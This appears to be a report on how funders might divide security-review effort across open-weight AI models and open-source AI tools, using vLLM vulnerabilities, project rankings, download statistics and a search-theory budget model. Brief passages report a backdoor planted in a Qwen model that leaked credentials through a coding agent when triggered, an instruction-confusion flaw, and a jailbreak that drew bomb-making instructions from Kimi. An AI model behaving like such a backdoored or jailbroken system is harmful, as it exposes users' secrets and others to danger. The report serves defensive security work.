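# Allocating security review across open-weight AI models and open-source AI tools

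## What is reviewed, and why release matters

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download and run. Weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that a developer adjusts during training and that hold what the model has learned. Examples of open-weight models include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Some developers also publish their training data and code, but many do not, so an open-weight model is not necessarily open-source. Programmers have written many open-source AI tools, which train models, serve them to users or connect them to other software.

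Security review is the search for vulnerabilities in open-weight models and open-source tools. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something a system's owner never meant to allow, such as reading private files or running commands on the owner's machine. A company that offers a closed model over the internet usually adds its own guardrails and monitoring. Open-weight models, however, often come as bare files, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, an account of guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA. Whoever downloads one has to check it or trust that someone else did.

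### Four layers of one installation

Suppose a company goes to Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, and downloads one that accepts text, pictures and video. To let its staff use the model, the company installs vLLM, an open-source inference server. This program loads the model into memory, takes requests and returns the model's answers. A reviewer could examine the weights, the file that contained them, vLLM's code, or the software vLLM depends on.

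A model's weights may contain a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Help Net Security reports that ProjectDiscovery, a security company, planted one in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. The researchers ran the altered model through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, and it leaked a project's credentials when the trigger appeared. A reviewer could not find this flaw by reading code, because it is in the weights, which are numbers that nobody can read like a program.

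The file is a separate risk because some formats can hold instructions as well as numbers. Developers have often distributed models in Pickle, a format that can run code when a program loads it. MITRE's *CVE-2025-24357* (2025) describes how vLLM loaded downloaded models with a protective setting switched off, so a malicious Pickle file could run code on the server. The company in the example would lose control of its machine before the model had answered any questions, even if the weights themselves were sound. Most models now come in a safer format, safetensors, which Corgea's *vllm* lists as immune to this flaw.

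Security review also covers code. Operating systems place a program's data at random memory addresses so that attackers cannot predict where it is. According to *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, anyone who sent vLLM an invalid image received an error message containing a real memory address. That leak reduced the possibilities an attacker had to guess among from 4 billion to about 8.

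To take control of the server, an attacker needed a second flaw in addition to the leaked memory address. That flaw was in a dependency, the image decoder in OpenCV and FFmpeg, two widely used media libraries. The decoder had a heap overflow, so a crafted picture could make it write past the memory set aside for it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) explains that an attacker could use both flaws to run commands on the server by sending it a link to a malicious video. A reviewer who read only vLLM's code might well have treated the leaky error message as a minor problem.

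A flaw in one layer can also prevent a fix in another from working. The vLLM team fixed the Pickle flaw in version 0.7.0 by turning on the protective setting. GitLab's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw* (2025) records that the setting did not work in PyTorch, the library that does the loading, before version 2.6.0. A company running the updated vLLM with an older PyTorch was therefore still exposed.

### From a scan to an audit

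Automated scans are the cheapest kind of review because they mostly use computing time, although an expert may have to prepare them. One type of scanner compares a project's dependencies with lists of known vulnerabilities. Another searches source code for suspicious patterns, and a third, called a fuzzer, feeds a program malformed input until it crashes. AI models can now also search code for flaws that nobody has listed.

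A short review takes hours of expert time. In late 2024, Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that funds open-source security, and the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which arranges audits, commissioned a review of 25 popular AI projects. Korczynski and Korczynski, of the security firm Ada Logics, spent four hours manually reviewing each project's code. They first worked out how people deploy the project and where untrusted input enters, then looked for obvious flaws. They found 10 AI-specific vulnerabilities across the 25 projects. In one, a user could word a message so that the model treated part of it as an instruction from the application's developer.

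The two reviewers call this the "bare minimum of efforts" and say that much remained to be discovered. Their less laborious checks found that 20 of the 25 projects relied on dependencies with known vulnerabilities, and five had 100 or more vulnerable dependencies. In a few projects, most of these were in example code, which users are less likely to deploy. The reviewers also set up fuzzing for one project, which can evidently find bugs that four hours of reading would miss. It took a few hours of preparation and a long-running machine, and has since found nearly 50 bugs, at least 10 of them relevant to security.

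A deep review takes weeks. The reviewers build the software, trace how untrusted data moves through it, write their own test programs and often return to check the fixes. Few projects get one. OSTIF's *Hack to the Future* reports that the organization published 24 audits in 2025 and worked on behalf of almost 50 projects.

Security review differs from testing a model for dangerous capabilities, which measures what the model can do for the person using it. The UK's AI Security Institute, for instance, tests models on simulated multistep cyberattacks. Other tests check whether a model's refusals hold. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Mindgard, a security firm, spent a week getting Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 past its safeguards until it produced bomb-making instructions. Both kinds of test concern harm a user could do to other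 people, whereas a security review looks for ways an outsider could harm the user or whoever depends on the user's systems. A model too weak to help any criminal can still contain a backdoor. Reviewers look for backdoors partly by watching how a model behaves, as capability testers do, but this work counts as security review because of whom a backdoor is meant to harm.

### What happens to a flaw after someone finds it

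The reviewer's findings go to the maintainers, the people, often volunteers, who look after a project and decide which changes enter it. Before anyone repairs a reported flaw, someone has to triage it, which means checking that it is real, new and serious. Triage includes reproducing the problem, looking for an existing fix and judging severity, which is how bad the consequences would be if an attacker used the flaw. Severity is usually scored out of 10. The vLLM video flaw scores 9.8, or Critical, because an attacker needs no login and no user has to click on anything, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778*. Severity does not account for reach, which is how much harm a flaw in a project could do given who depends on it and how, so a 9.8 in a program that ten people run may matter less than a 6 in FFmpeg.

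Known vulnerabilities normally get a CVE record, a uniquely numbered entry in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. A short list of records doesn't show that a project is secure. Of the 25 AI projects, 12 had no CVE from the previous two years, probably because nobody had looked for vulnerabilities. Korczynski and Korczynski found no trace of earlier security work on any of those 12. Maintainers also sometimes ship a fix without publishing an advisory, as Anthropic (2026) notes on the public dashboard of flaws its models have found.

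Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maintainers privately and publishes the details after a fix or an agreed deadline. The usual deadline has been 90 days, a convention that Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, did much to establish. When the team earlier let vendors choose the date, many fixes took more than six months and some never came (Google Project Zero, 2019). Under the deadline, vendors had fixed 95.5% of the team's 2,131 reported vulnerabilities on time as of July 2025. By contrast, OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) leaves the timeline open by default.

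In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic both announced shorter disclosure limits, described in Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) and Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

| Who reports | Which flaws | Time until publication | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | all severities | 90 days, fixed or not | November 2026 |
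| Project Zero | all severities | 60 days, fixed or not | 2 February 2027 |
| Project Zero | all severities | 30 days, fixed or not | 3 January 2028 |
| Anthropic | critical and high | 30 days, or when a patch appears | reports from 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic | all others | 45 days, or when a patch appears | reports from 1 January 2027 |

Anthropic generally withholds full technical details for 30 days after a patch, and aims for 7 days when attackers are already using a flaw. Project Zero follows a separate Google policy for such flaws.

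Both organisations argue that language models have made it much more likely that someone else will find the same flaw while it is still secret. They disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect the deadline for fixing it. Project Zero's researchers point out that severity does not change how likely attackers are to find a flaw, so they apply the same deadline to every flaw. The vendors they consulted warned that harsh deadlines could push them to fix the flaws Project Zero reports before more serious ones. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, expects maintainers to "burn out and give up".

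That worry applies especially to AI tools. Of the 25 projects that Ada Logics examined, 16 had no security policy, so anyone who found a flaw had no stated way to report it privately, and two were inactive. If nobody is there to respond to a report, a 30-day limit mostly means that attackers will read about an unfixed flaw sooner. Before a review of such a project starts, whoever is paying for it should settle who will fix the flaws.

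### Release as a deadline

Before a developer publishes a model, it can fix a flaw by retraining the model or repackaging the file, and no outsider holds a flawed copy. After publication, the developer can post corrected weights and delete the old ones, but this doesn't fix the copies other people have already downloaded, or the versions that others have retrained, merged or compressed and passed on. As researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe, quoted by Help Net Security, put it, "The original developer cannot control every copy or subsequent modification." The provider of a closed model avoids this problem because it can replace the model on its own servers.

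Flaws in code are easier to fix after release than flaws in model weights, because maintainers can issue a patch and users can install it, though many users are slow to do so. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* uses the term "patch gap" for the period between a fix becoming available and users installing it. Willis (2025), of Project Zero, distinguishes an upstream patch gap, in which a library has been fixed but the products built on it have not yet adopted the fix. An inference server that relies on a media library is exposed to both delays.

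Attackers can also use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that Himanshu Anand, a security analyst, used a language model to help turn published patches for React, a common web framework, into a working exploit in that time. Anyone still running the old version is then in more danger than before the patch came out. Catching a flaw before release avoids this danger. Early review matters even more for model weights, because users can't simply apply a patch after release.

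Review "before release" can mean two things. It can mean review before the project's own release, which the developer schedules and can postpone. Only reviewers with private access can do this work. It can also mean review before the release of a more capable AI that could find and exploit flaws in software already in use. Anthropic began its Project Glasswing with this second deadline in mind, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in May that many companies would soon have models as capable as the one Anthropic was then withholding. The maintainers of vLLM cannot postpone the release of such a model and do not know when it will happen.

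The date also differs between flaws, because each stronger model brings another set within reach. For some flaws it has already passed. In April 2026 a team published a Linux flaw that affected nearly every distribution since 2017 and that an AI scan had found in about an hour. The Decoder reports that attackers were using it within days.

The first deadline favours spending the review budget on models that nobody outside the developer has used yet, while the second favours old, widely installed code such as FFmpeg. The two deadlines coincide when the project awaiting release is an open-weight model that is good at finding flaws, because its publication is also the deadline for reviewing everyone else's software.

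### The decision

Funders of security review have fixed budgets and far more candidate projects than they can cover, so they have to choose which projects to review, how deeply to review each, and which cannot wait. Alpha-Omega's *Scaling Open Source Security with AI*, for example, announces $12.5 million pooled from seven technology companies and divisions. Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation manage the money, which has to serve open-source software in general. Smaller budgets involve the same trade-off. Spending four hours on each of 25 projects takes 100 hours, or about two and a half weeks of one expert's time. A funder could instead spend those hours on a deep review of one project and leave the other 24 unexamined.

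## Rankings of projects: what they measure and where they disagree

A funder with 100 hours of expert time wants to use them where a flaw would do the most harm. Nobody keeps a register of who runs which open-source software, so the funder has to estimate reach from indirect evidence. For code, this includes contributors, releases and mentions by other projects, while for models it is mostly download counts. Rankings based on different evidence have quite different projects at the top.

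### The Criticality Score

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes a ranking called the Criticality Score, which runs from 0 to 1. The formula, by the programmer Rob Pike, is a weighted average:

C = Σ αᵢ · [ log(1 + Sᵢ) / log(1 + max(Sᵢ, Tᵢ)) ] ÷ Σ αᵢ

Sᵢ is the value of one signal, such as the project's age in months, and αᵢ is that signal's weight. Tᵢ is a threshold, and any project that reaches it scores the maximum of 1 on that signal. Because of the logarithms, early increases count for more than later ones. The threshold for age is 120 months, so a 12-month-old project scores log(13)/log(121), or about 0.53, although it has reached only a tenth of the threshold.

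OpenSSF's *Open Source Project Criticality Score (Beta)* lists ten signals. The table applies them to two invented projects, a year-old AI inference server and a 20-year-old library that its maintainers consider finished. Each cell gives an assumed value and its weighted points.

| Signal | Weight | Threshold | AI server | Old library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age in months | 1 | 120 | 12: 0.53 | 240: 1.00 |
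| Months since last update | −1 | 120 | 0: 0 | 12: −0.53 |
| Contributors | 2 | 5,000 | 300: 1.34 | 20: 0.71 |
| Contributors' organisations | 1 | 10 | 10: 1.00 | 3: 0.58 |
| Commits (saved changes) per week | 1 | 1,000 | 100: 0.67 | 0: 0 |
| Releases in the past year | 0.5 | 26 | 26: 0.50 | 0: 0 |
| Issues closed in 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 | 2,000: 0.45 | 2: 0.06 |
| Issues updated in 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 | 3,000: 0.47 | 5: 0.11 |
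| Comments per issue | 1 | 15 | 4: 0.58 | 2: 0.40 |
| Mentions in commit messages | 2 | 500,000 | 1,000: 1.05 | 200: 0.81 |
| **Score (points ÷ 8.5)** | | | **0.78** | **0.37** |

The age signal does little to keep out AI projects that became popular within months. The server loses 0.47 of a point for being new, but the weights add up to 8.5, so its final score falls by only 0.055. A three-month-old project would lose 0.084. Fast-growing AI tools can make up for this loss with frequent releases and busy issue trackers.

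The old library scores much lower under the formula. Even if 500,000 commit messages mentioned it, its score would rise only to 0.51, well below the server's. Most of the signals measure how active the developers are, and a library can be used almost everywhere while nobody has a reason to change it.

The last signal comes closest to measuring use but is also the crudest. It counts how often programmers mention a project in commit messages, usually when they update to a new version of it. OpenSSF itself calls the method "hack-ish". Programmers have less reason to mention a server they only run, so the count probably understates the use of tools like vLLM. It also can't include mentions in closed commercial code.

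The score is a poor guide to how much more one project matters than another. OpenSSF's sample run on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, found 454,393 mentions. Linux Foundation's *LF Open Source Index* works through a sample project with 39,830 mentions and otherwise similar figures. That elevenfold difference moves the score by about 0.04. A funder who split a budget in proportion to the scores would give the two projects nearly equal shares. (The Linux Foundation's example also divides by 9.5, although its listed weights sum to 8.5. Its result of 0.841 should be 0.941.)

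Despite these faults, the Linux Foundation still uses the score to choose which outside projects to show on its public dashboard, and it eventually wants to cover the top 10,000. Its staff also adjust the list by hand and exclude mirrors, which are read-only copies of projects developed elsewhere. Excluding mirrors avoids duplicates, but it could remove a project that has only a mirror on GitHub.

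### The Harvard census and expert lists

For Census II, Harvard's Laboratory for Innovation Science and the Linux Foundation looked instead at the software companies run. They used data from security firms that scan their customers' applications and list the open-source libraries inside, which captures private use that no public counter records. According to the Linux Foundation (2022), the data included over half a million observations from thousands of companies. The resulting list, released in March 2022, names more than a thousand widely deployed libraries.

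A newer edition, *Census III of Free and Open Source Software* (Linux Foundation, 2024), came out in December 2024 and uses data from four scanning firms (FOSSA, Snyk, Sonatype and Black Duck). Wheeler (2024), one of the census's four authors, warns in *Now available* that it necessarily undercounts system packages. The scans look inside applications, so they can easily miss a compression tool or media decoder that comes with the operating system.

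In *Apples and apples?*, published by OpenSSF, Plate (2022), a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, checked whether the Criticality Score and Census II agree. He started with the census's 1,833 distinct packages. Only 1,342 had a valid GitHub address, so he could not score the other 27%. The rest averaged 0.45 on the Criticality Score, and the lowest scored 0.02, although the census had picked these packages because companies depend on them so widely.

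Plate then compared the census projects with the 200 highest-scoring projects in each programming language and found a "relatively small" overlap. Some of the gap was unavoidable because the 695 JavaScript packages in the census came from 576 projects, and a list of 200 could include at most 35% of them. He also suggests that many Java and JavaScript projects never publish packages for other programs to use, so a census of libraries would not find them. The census data also had a lag, because the companies' applications, scanned in 2020, contained libraries that their developers had chosen years earlier. This matters for AI because the tools a company installed last year may not have existed when the scanning firms collected their data.

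Plate's findings support using both lists, as Alpha-Omega did. An OpenSSF working group had merged the Criticality Score, the Harvard census and OSTIF's audit programme into a single interim list, according to InfoQ's *OpenSSF Announces the Alpha-Omega Project to Improve Software Supply Chain Security*. The group called a project critical if a serious flaw in it, or an attacker's takeover of it, could have an especially large impact, which is close to what this report calls reach. Experts can apply this definition to a project that leaves few public traces, but only if they have heard of the project.

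Merging rankings helps less when they all miss the same projects. Nesbitt (2026), who has supplied data to several rankings, argues in *the mismeasure of open source* that most use about a dozen signals, chosen because they are easy to download. An old library written in C tends to reach users as a copy inside other programs, so download counters and dependency lists miss it. Its developers may work by mailing list, so their activity doesn't appear on GitHub, and they may rarely change the code because the file format it reads is stable. Each signal then understates the library's importance, and averaging the signals can't correct the error.

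FFmpeg, the media library behind the vLLM video flaw, is one of Nesbitt's examples of projects developed mainly outside GitHub. Reviewers following a ranking could therefore easily have examined vLLM but missed the decoder that made the attack possible.

Some projects never get a score. The first census, in 2015, considered only Debian Linux packages above a popularity threshold. According to Nesbitt, this excluded sudo and polkit, two programs that control who may act as a machine's administrator. The census included xz-utils, the compression software found to contain a planted backdoor in 2024, but gave it 6 points out of 13 and placed it in row 254.

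Nesbitt's main complaint is that rankings record missing data as zero, so a project with a missing download count looks the same as one with no downloads. It would be better to mark the missing values "unknown" and list those projects separately for someone who knows the software to go through by hand. That would take a few hours and might well turn up another project as important as FFmpeg.

### Security practice is a separate question

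OpenSSF also publishes Scorecard, which rates a project's security practices from 0 to 10. According to the Atlantic Council, its checks include whether developers sign their releases, whether maintainers come from several organisations and whether the project uses automated security tools. The score doesn't measure how many people a flaw would harm, so a hobby program with no users can score higher than a library installed on every phone.

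Scorecard is an imperfect measure even of security practice. Nesbitt points out that several checks test for GitHub features, so a project that has reviewed every change by mailing list for twenty years can score below a weekend project that uses GitHub's default settings. If funders reward high scores, maintainers also have a reason to satisfy the checks without adopting the practices they are meant to measure.

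Plate nevertheless proposes combining importance with security practice, so that money goes where it reduces the most risk. Simply adding or multiplying the two scores doesn't work well. Suppose a funder rescales Scorecard to run from 0 (good practice) to 1 (poor practice) and adds it to an importance score from 0 to 1. A perfectly run project that everyone uses then ties with a badly run project that nobody uses, because both score 1. If the funder multiplies instead, the important project scores zero, even though well-run projects can still have vulnerabilities.

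It makes more sense for the funder to shortlist projects by importance first, then use Scorecard to decide what kind of help each one needs. An important project with strong practices can probably handle the results of a deep review. One with nobody to answer reports may need money for a maintainer first. Where Scorecard has no result, someone should check the project's practices by hand.

### How concentrated model downloads are

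The Criticality Score covers only GitHub projects, so it leaves out most open-weight models, which developers publish on Hugging Face. The usual measure there is downloads. A model can consist of many files, so Hugging Face counts requests for only certain files to avoid counting one download several times, according to its *Models Download Stats*.

If a few models account for most use, a modest budget could cover much of the risk. Downloads are concentrated, but published estimates of how concentrated they are differ enormously. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that 249 of 714,018 models, or 0.035%, accounted for 80% of downloads. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that 2,875 models accounted for 49.6%. At four hours per model, the time Ada Logics gave each AI project, one expert would need about 25 weeks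 to review 249 models and almost six years to review 2,875.

Much of the gap probably comes from how the researchers counted downloads. The forecasting study used Hugging Face's running totals, which count every download, even when a program fetches the same model every night. Longpre and colleagues used the site's complete download history from June 2020 to August 2025 and counted one download per user per day. They also built their sample from the 200 most-downloaded models of each week, so its 2,875 models are not simply the most downloaded overall. Hugging Face (2026) attributes the same 49.6% to just 200 models, apparently a misreading of that weekly sampling. A funder who planned around 200 models would badly underestimate the review work.

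More recent figures also show that downloads are heavily concentrated. In *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, Friedman examined the 3,000 most-downloaded models on 9 July 2026. The top ten had 24.8% of that group's downloads, and the top 100 had 53.4%. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a short summary of Hugging Face's own mid-year figures, reports that 1.5% of repositories received 99.2% of downloads and that no model released in 2026 had reached the top 25.

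Publishers may be a better unit for review than models. According to Hugging Face, 50 publishers accounted for about 80% of all downloads in late 2025. A review would do the most good before a model's release, when the model has no downloads. Its publisher usually has a record by then, though, and a funder could ask those 50 publishers for early access to their next models.

After release, it is fairer to judge a new model against others at the same age. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) divides a model's downloads after a given number of days by those of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age. For models with 1 to 5 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), the tenth-ranked model had about 24,000 downloads after a week. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B had 166,000, almost seven times as many, so a reviewer could have picked it out within days.

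Early popularity can fade. MiniMax M2.1 was at 4.16 times its benchmark after seven days but only 0.78 times after 90 days, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b stayed near 20 times its benchmark for six months. Lambert and Brand find that their measure separates recent models clearly within 30 days. Waiting 30 days gives a better ranking, but by then people have copies that nobody can take back.

### Likes, derivatives and deployments

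Likes are a weak guide to how much a model is used, and Hugging Face acknowledges that they do not always reflect usage. The most-liked model on Hugging Face is DeepSeek-R1, a large model that made headlines in 2025. The most-downloaded model in Friedman's sample, with 255.4 million downloads, was all-MiniLM-L6-v2. It is a small model, little known outside the field, that turns sentences into numbers so that software can compare their meanings.

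Derivatives are models made by retraining or otherwise adapting another model. The number of derivatives a model has matters because they may inherit its flaws. By one measure, derivatives are even more concentrated than downloads. In *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, 52 of 4,121 base models accounted for 80% of retrained versions. But the count depends on how uploaders label their models. Hugging Face counts more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, or over 200,000 if it includes every model that tags Qwen. Lambert and Brand exclude derivatives with five or fewer downloads, but spam still distorted their figures for June 2024.

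The most direct evidence would be a record of what people run. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, publishes part of such a record. It measures tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Lambert and Brand found that Meta's Llama had 476 million downloads by March 2026, second only to Qwen, but its share of OpenRouter's open-model tokens had fallen to zero by August 2025. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash had few downloads, but it had 27.2% of the tokens within about a month of its release in December 2025.

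Llama's zero doesn't mean that people had stopped using it. Lambert and Brand received data only on each month's ten most-used models, so Llama may have been eleventh. A hospital that runs Llama on its own computers would not appear in the data. Longpre and colleagues rejected OpenRouter because its users and its choice of models are unrepresentative. Lambert and Brand find that the available measures mostly show the same trends. That may be good enough to compare countries or companies, but a review team has to choose individual models, and a single count can be badly misleading for a model such as MiMo.

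### Private use, machines and bought stars

Download counts miss most private use. A company can download a model once, store it and serve it to thousands of staff, and cloud providers do the same for their customers. Some users, particularly in China, get models from other sites such as ModelScope. The problem is larger for code. Nesbitt mentions a listing that gave curl, a tool for transferring data, ten thousand downloads a year, although curl has around twenty billion installations.

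Automated downloads, by contrast, inflate the figures. vLLM's developers test each change to their code with an automated system that downloads OPT-125M, a small, outdated model that hardly anyone uses. To reduce such noise, Longpre and colleagues base some of their results only on downloads during a model's first year. This works for tracking trends, but it is risky for choosing which models to review, because it also excludes genuine use of older models, whose flaws an attacker can exploit as easily as those in new ones.

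The site has also recorded tens of millions of requests from coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, according to Hugging Face (2026). These requests are harder to filter out than those from test systems, because an agent may be fetching a model that someone means to use.

Volunteers often compress popular models to run on ordinary computers and publish the copies under their own names. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, one such group, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of downloads, against 9.6% for DeepSeek's own account. A ranking that counts each repository separately splits one model's users among many entries. Adding the copies together gives a better estimate of reach, but a reviewer who checks only the original file has not checked the copy that most users run.

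For tools, the most visible popularity measure is the GitHub star, a bookmark that anyone with an account can give. Popularity also guided the choice of the 25 AI projects that Ada Logics reviewed. But stars can be bought, and *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) identified about six million suspected fakes from 2019 to 2024. Some buyers use them to make a young project look successful, and others to make malware look trustworthy. Genuine stars can mislead too, because they mostly reflect what programmers notice. Nesbitt notes that ICU, a text-handling library in every web browser, has only about 3,500 stars.

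### Choosing the models that scientists use

A global ranking is also the wrong list for a funder concerned with one group of users. A model that most astronomers rely on might not appear among Hugging Face's top thousand. Indiana University will instead examine the open models that scientists use most, with a $1.18 million grant from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Университет Индианы займётся поиском уязвимостей в открытых ИИ-моделях* ("Indiana University will search for vulnerabilities in open AI models").

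Sagar Samtani leads the project. His team will first identify the most popular open models in science and map their vulnerabilities. It will then build AI-assisted tools that help researchers judge risks, find safer alternatives and generate patches. Finally, it will test the work with Jetstream2, an NSF cloud service that supports hundreds of research projects. The team is looking for backdoors and for ways that a model could leak patient data or unpublished research. Students in Samtani's laboratory began collecting Hugging Face models and checking their source code in 2023, according to Indiana University's Kelley School of Business, which houses the laboratory.

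The ranking depends heavily on how the team measures popularity. Hugging Face download totals would mostly produce the same general-purpose models as every other ranking. Usage records from a service like Jetstream2 would be more informative, since they could show what scientists run, including models they downloaded only once.

Another NSF grant, of $896,000, pays for University of Illinois staff to document the models and datasets behind large allocations of computing time, whether or not they are popular, according to Help Net Security's *VERITAS project could change the way scientists secure AI* (2026). An engineer at the university's supercomputing centre will also review technically novel AI projects before they go live. That could catch a flaw in a model that only one laboratory uses, which a survey of the most popular models would miss.

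## A mathematical model of dividing a review budget

Rankings can help a funder decide which projects matter most, but not how many hours of review each one should get. The US Navy had a similar problem in the Second World War, when it had to divide limited search time between stretches of sea where a submarine might be. Bernard Koopman worked out the mathematics in a confidential report and later published it in an open journal (Koopman, 1957). *Search Theory* (Richardson, 1986) lists the 1966 search for a hydrogen bomb lost off Spain and the 1968 search for the submarine Scorpion among the successful uses of search theory.

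The same mathematics applies to security review, with projects in place of stretches of sea and flaws in place of submarines. The worked cases below use illustrative numbers that keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates for real projects.

### What one review is worth

A review prevents harm only if the project has a serious flaw, the reviewer finds it, and a fix reaches users before an attacker does. The expected value of a review is therefore

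V = r × p × d(t) × f

Here r is the project's reach, p is the chance that it has a serious flaw, d(t) is the chance that t hours of review find that flaw, and f is the chance that the fix arrives in time. Suppose a tool has a reach of 1, a 50% chance of a serious flaw and a 60% chance of a timely fix. A four-hour review with an 18% chance of finding the flaw is worth 1 × 0.5 × 0.18 × 0.6, or about 0.05.

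Because the factors multiply, one low factor can make the product small even when the others are high. A deep review of a widely used project has almost no value if nobody will fix the problems it finds. Two projects with the same reach can also need very different amounts of review time, for instance if experts audited one of them last year, which lowers its p.

*The Industrial Age of Hacking*, by Nosco, Marrero and colleagues from the US armed forces and the National Security Agency, gives a similar formula for choosing targets: P = (L × V) − (T × S). The profit P is the likelihood L of success times its value V, minus the time T the work takes times the skill S it requires. The model here omits the cost term because the budget is fixed at 100 hours. It therefore treats all hours alike, even though an hour of a leading expert's time costs more than an hour of a beginner's.

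The model also adds up the values of different projects as if their flaws were separate. If several projects contain the same faulty library, the sum counts one flaw several times. The model treats f as constant too, although maintainers who receive more reports than they can handle will fix fewer of them in time.

### The detection curve

The worked cases use this detection curve, with t in hours:

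d(t) = 1 − exp(−t/20)

Each hour of review has about a 5% chance of finding the flaw if earlier hours missed it. The chance of having found it is 18% after 4 hours, 63% after 20 hours, and 92% after 50 hours.

*A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) explains this shape by dividing a searcher's path into many short, independent segments, each with a small chance of passing close enough to the target. If the searcher sweeps an area x times as large as the region, the chance that all N segments miss is about (1 − x/N)^N, which approaches exp(−x) as N grows. Sweeping an area equal to the whole region finds the target only 63% of the time, because some of the path crosses water already covered.

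On this reading, 20 hours is the time a reviewer would need to cover the whole project once without repeating any work. A perfectly systematic reviewer's detection curve would rise in a straight line to 100% at 20 hours. Engler calls the random-search assumption "conservative yet realistic", because navigational errors make every real search partly random. Reviewers similarly reread code, lose track of what they have checked and overlook flaws in front of them.

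For fuzzers, the curve has a more direct justification. If each random input has a chance q of triggering a particular flaw, the probability that n inputs will trigger it at least once is 1 − (1 − q)^n (Böhme and Falk, 2020, *Fuzzing*). When q is small, this is almost exactly the exponential curve.

In *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (1961), de Guenin, who worked for the oil company Esso, found that the exponential curve had "definite drawbacks" outside many military uses, and he extended Koopman's method to other curves. Most of the conclusions below require only that each additional hour on a project adds less than the one before. They can fail when a reviewer must spend days learning a system before finding anything.

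### Many short reviews or a few deep ones

Suppose first that all 25 projects have a reach of 1 and contain exactly one serious flaw each, and that maintainers fix every flaw in time. The value of a plan is then the average number of flaws it finds. Spending four hours on each project finds 25 × 0.181, or about 4.5, flaws. Two 50-hour reviews find about 1.8, and one 100-hour review finds slightly less than 1.

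Short reviews find more flaws because the first hour on an untouched project has a 4.9% chance of finding its flaw, while the fiftieth hour on the same project adds only 0.4%. The size of the advantage depends on the 20-hour figure. If flaws were easier to find, with a figure of 5 hours, 25 short reviews would find 13.8 flaws and two deep ones would find 2.0. At 100 hours, the totals would be 0.98 and 0.79. When flaws are that hard to find, returns do not fall much even over a 50-hour review, so spreading the hours gains little.

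Real flaws also differ in how hard they are to find. Böhme and Falk ran a fuzzer 20 times on each of 25 programs with a known vulnerability. It found the flaw in c-ares, a library that looks up internet addresses, within 20 seconds in every run. It did not find the flaws in HarfBuzz, which handles text, or Little CMS, which handles colour, in any run.

Suppose half the projects have an easy flaw, with a figure of 5 hours in the detection curve, and half have a hard one, with a figure of 80 hours. The short reviews then have an even larger lead, finding 7.5 flaws against 1.5 for the deep reviews, but 6.9 of the 7.5 are easy. The short reviews find 0.61 hard flaws and the deep reviews find 0.46. A funder who counts findings will therefore overrate short reviews if attackers mainly use hard-to-find flaws, or if cheap automated scans would have caught the easy ones anyway.

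Differences in difficulty also affect what a funder should conclude when a review finds nothing. Suppose a project had a 50% chance of containing a flaw before a 50-hour review found nothing. With the original curve, the chance that a flaw remains is about 8%. With the mixture of easy and hard flaws, it is 21%, because the review would have caught an easy flaw but might well have missed a hard one. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) is more pessimistic, arguing that when a fuzzer runs for 300 hours without finding anything, the result is little or no evidence about the flaws that remain.

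### The cost of getting started

Reviewers have to prepare before they can search a project, which the model has so far left out. Nosco and colleagues describe hackers gathering the source code, building and running the program, and writing a harness, a small program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to the software under test. The reviewers at Ada Logics spent part of their four hours on each AI project working out how people deploy it.

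Suppose preparation takes three hours per project and finds no flaws. Each four-hour review then has one hour left for searching, and the 25 reviews together find 1.2 flaws. Two deep reviews spend six hours in total on preparation and find 1.8 flaws. The short reviews find fewer flaws in total than the deep ones once preparation takes more than about two and a half hours.

Neither plan is the best one, though. If a reviewer searches for s hours after preparing, each project takes s + 3 hours, so the funder should choose s to maximize

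[1 − exp(−s/20)] ÷ (s + 3)

The reviews find the most flaws per hour with about 10 hours of searching per project, or 13 hours including preparation. After those 10 hours, another hour of searching has about a 3% chance of finding the flaw, which equals the hourly average over all 13 hours. A reviewer who stops earlier spends too much of the budget on preparation, and one who continues would find more flaws by starting another project. The budget covers about eight projects of this length, and the reviews find 3.0 flaws on average.

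The table shows how the best plan changes with preparation time. The figures are average numbers of flaws found with 100 hours.

| Preparation per project | 25 reviews of 4 hours | 2 reviews of 50 hours | Best equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 1.8 | 25 projects: 4.5 |
| 1 hour | 3.5 | 1.8 | 14 projects: 3.7 |
| 3 hours | 1.2 | 1.8 | 8 projects: 3.0 |
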